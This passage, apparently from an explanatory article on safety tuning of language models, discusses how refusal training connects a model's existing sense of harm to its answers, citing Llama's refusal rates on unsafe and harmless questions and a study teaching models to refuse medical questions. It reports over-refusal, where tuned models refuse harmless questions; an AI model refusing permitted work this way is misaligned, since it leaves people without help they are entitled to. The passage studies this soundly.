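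The requests may not have taught the models anything new about harm. Training without requests may just be a poor way to connect a model's existing knowledge to its answers. The results with Alpaca suggest this for Llama, since including the requests only reduced the number of refusals it needed. Llama refused 91% of the unsafe questions and 22% of the harmless ones after training on 100 refusals with their requests, compared with 90% and 24% after training on 500 refusals without requests.

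The results on the wording of safety answers are similarly ambiguous. AdvBench requests are so blatantly harmful that a model could raise its cut-off for refusal well above the level of harmless questions without answering any of those requests. Llama's improvement from 39% to 80% on harmless questions may therefore reflect a better cut-off, a better ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, or both.

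For plainly harmful requests, the evidence suggests that tuning mostly connects the model's existing recognition of harm to refusal. A few hundred examples are enough, and they work to some extent even with the requests left out. Tuning has more effect on borderline requests, such as the question about the balloon, and two developers who start from the same base model can get very different results.

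Tuning can also teach a model to refuse requests that pretraining gives it no reason to refuse. Rathi and Radford taught models to refuse medical questions, which web pages routinely answer. Less artificial cases arise where web pages disagree. When a user told LIMA about a crush on a colleague and asked how to get him to leave his girlfriend, LIMA replied that it is unethical to try to break up a happy couple. Many advice columns would agree, but many others would offer tips, so someone has to decide which answer the assistant should give.
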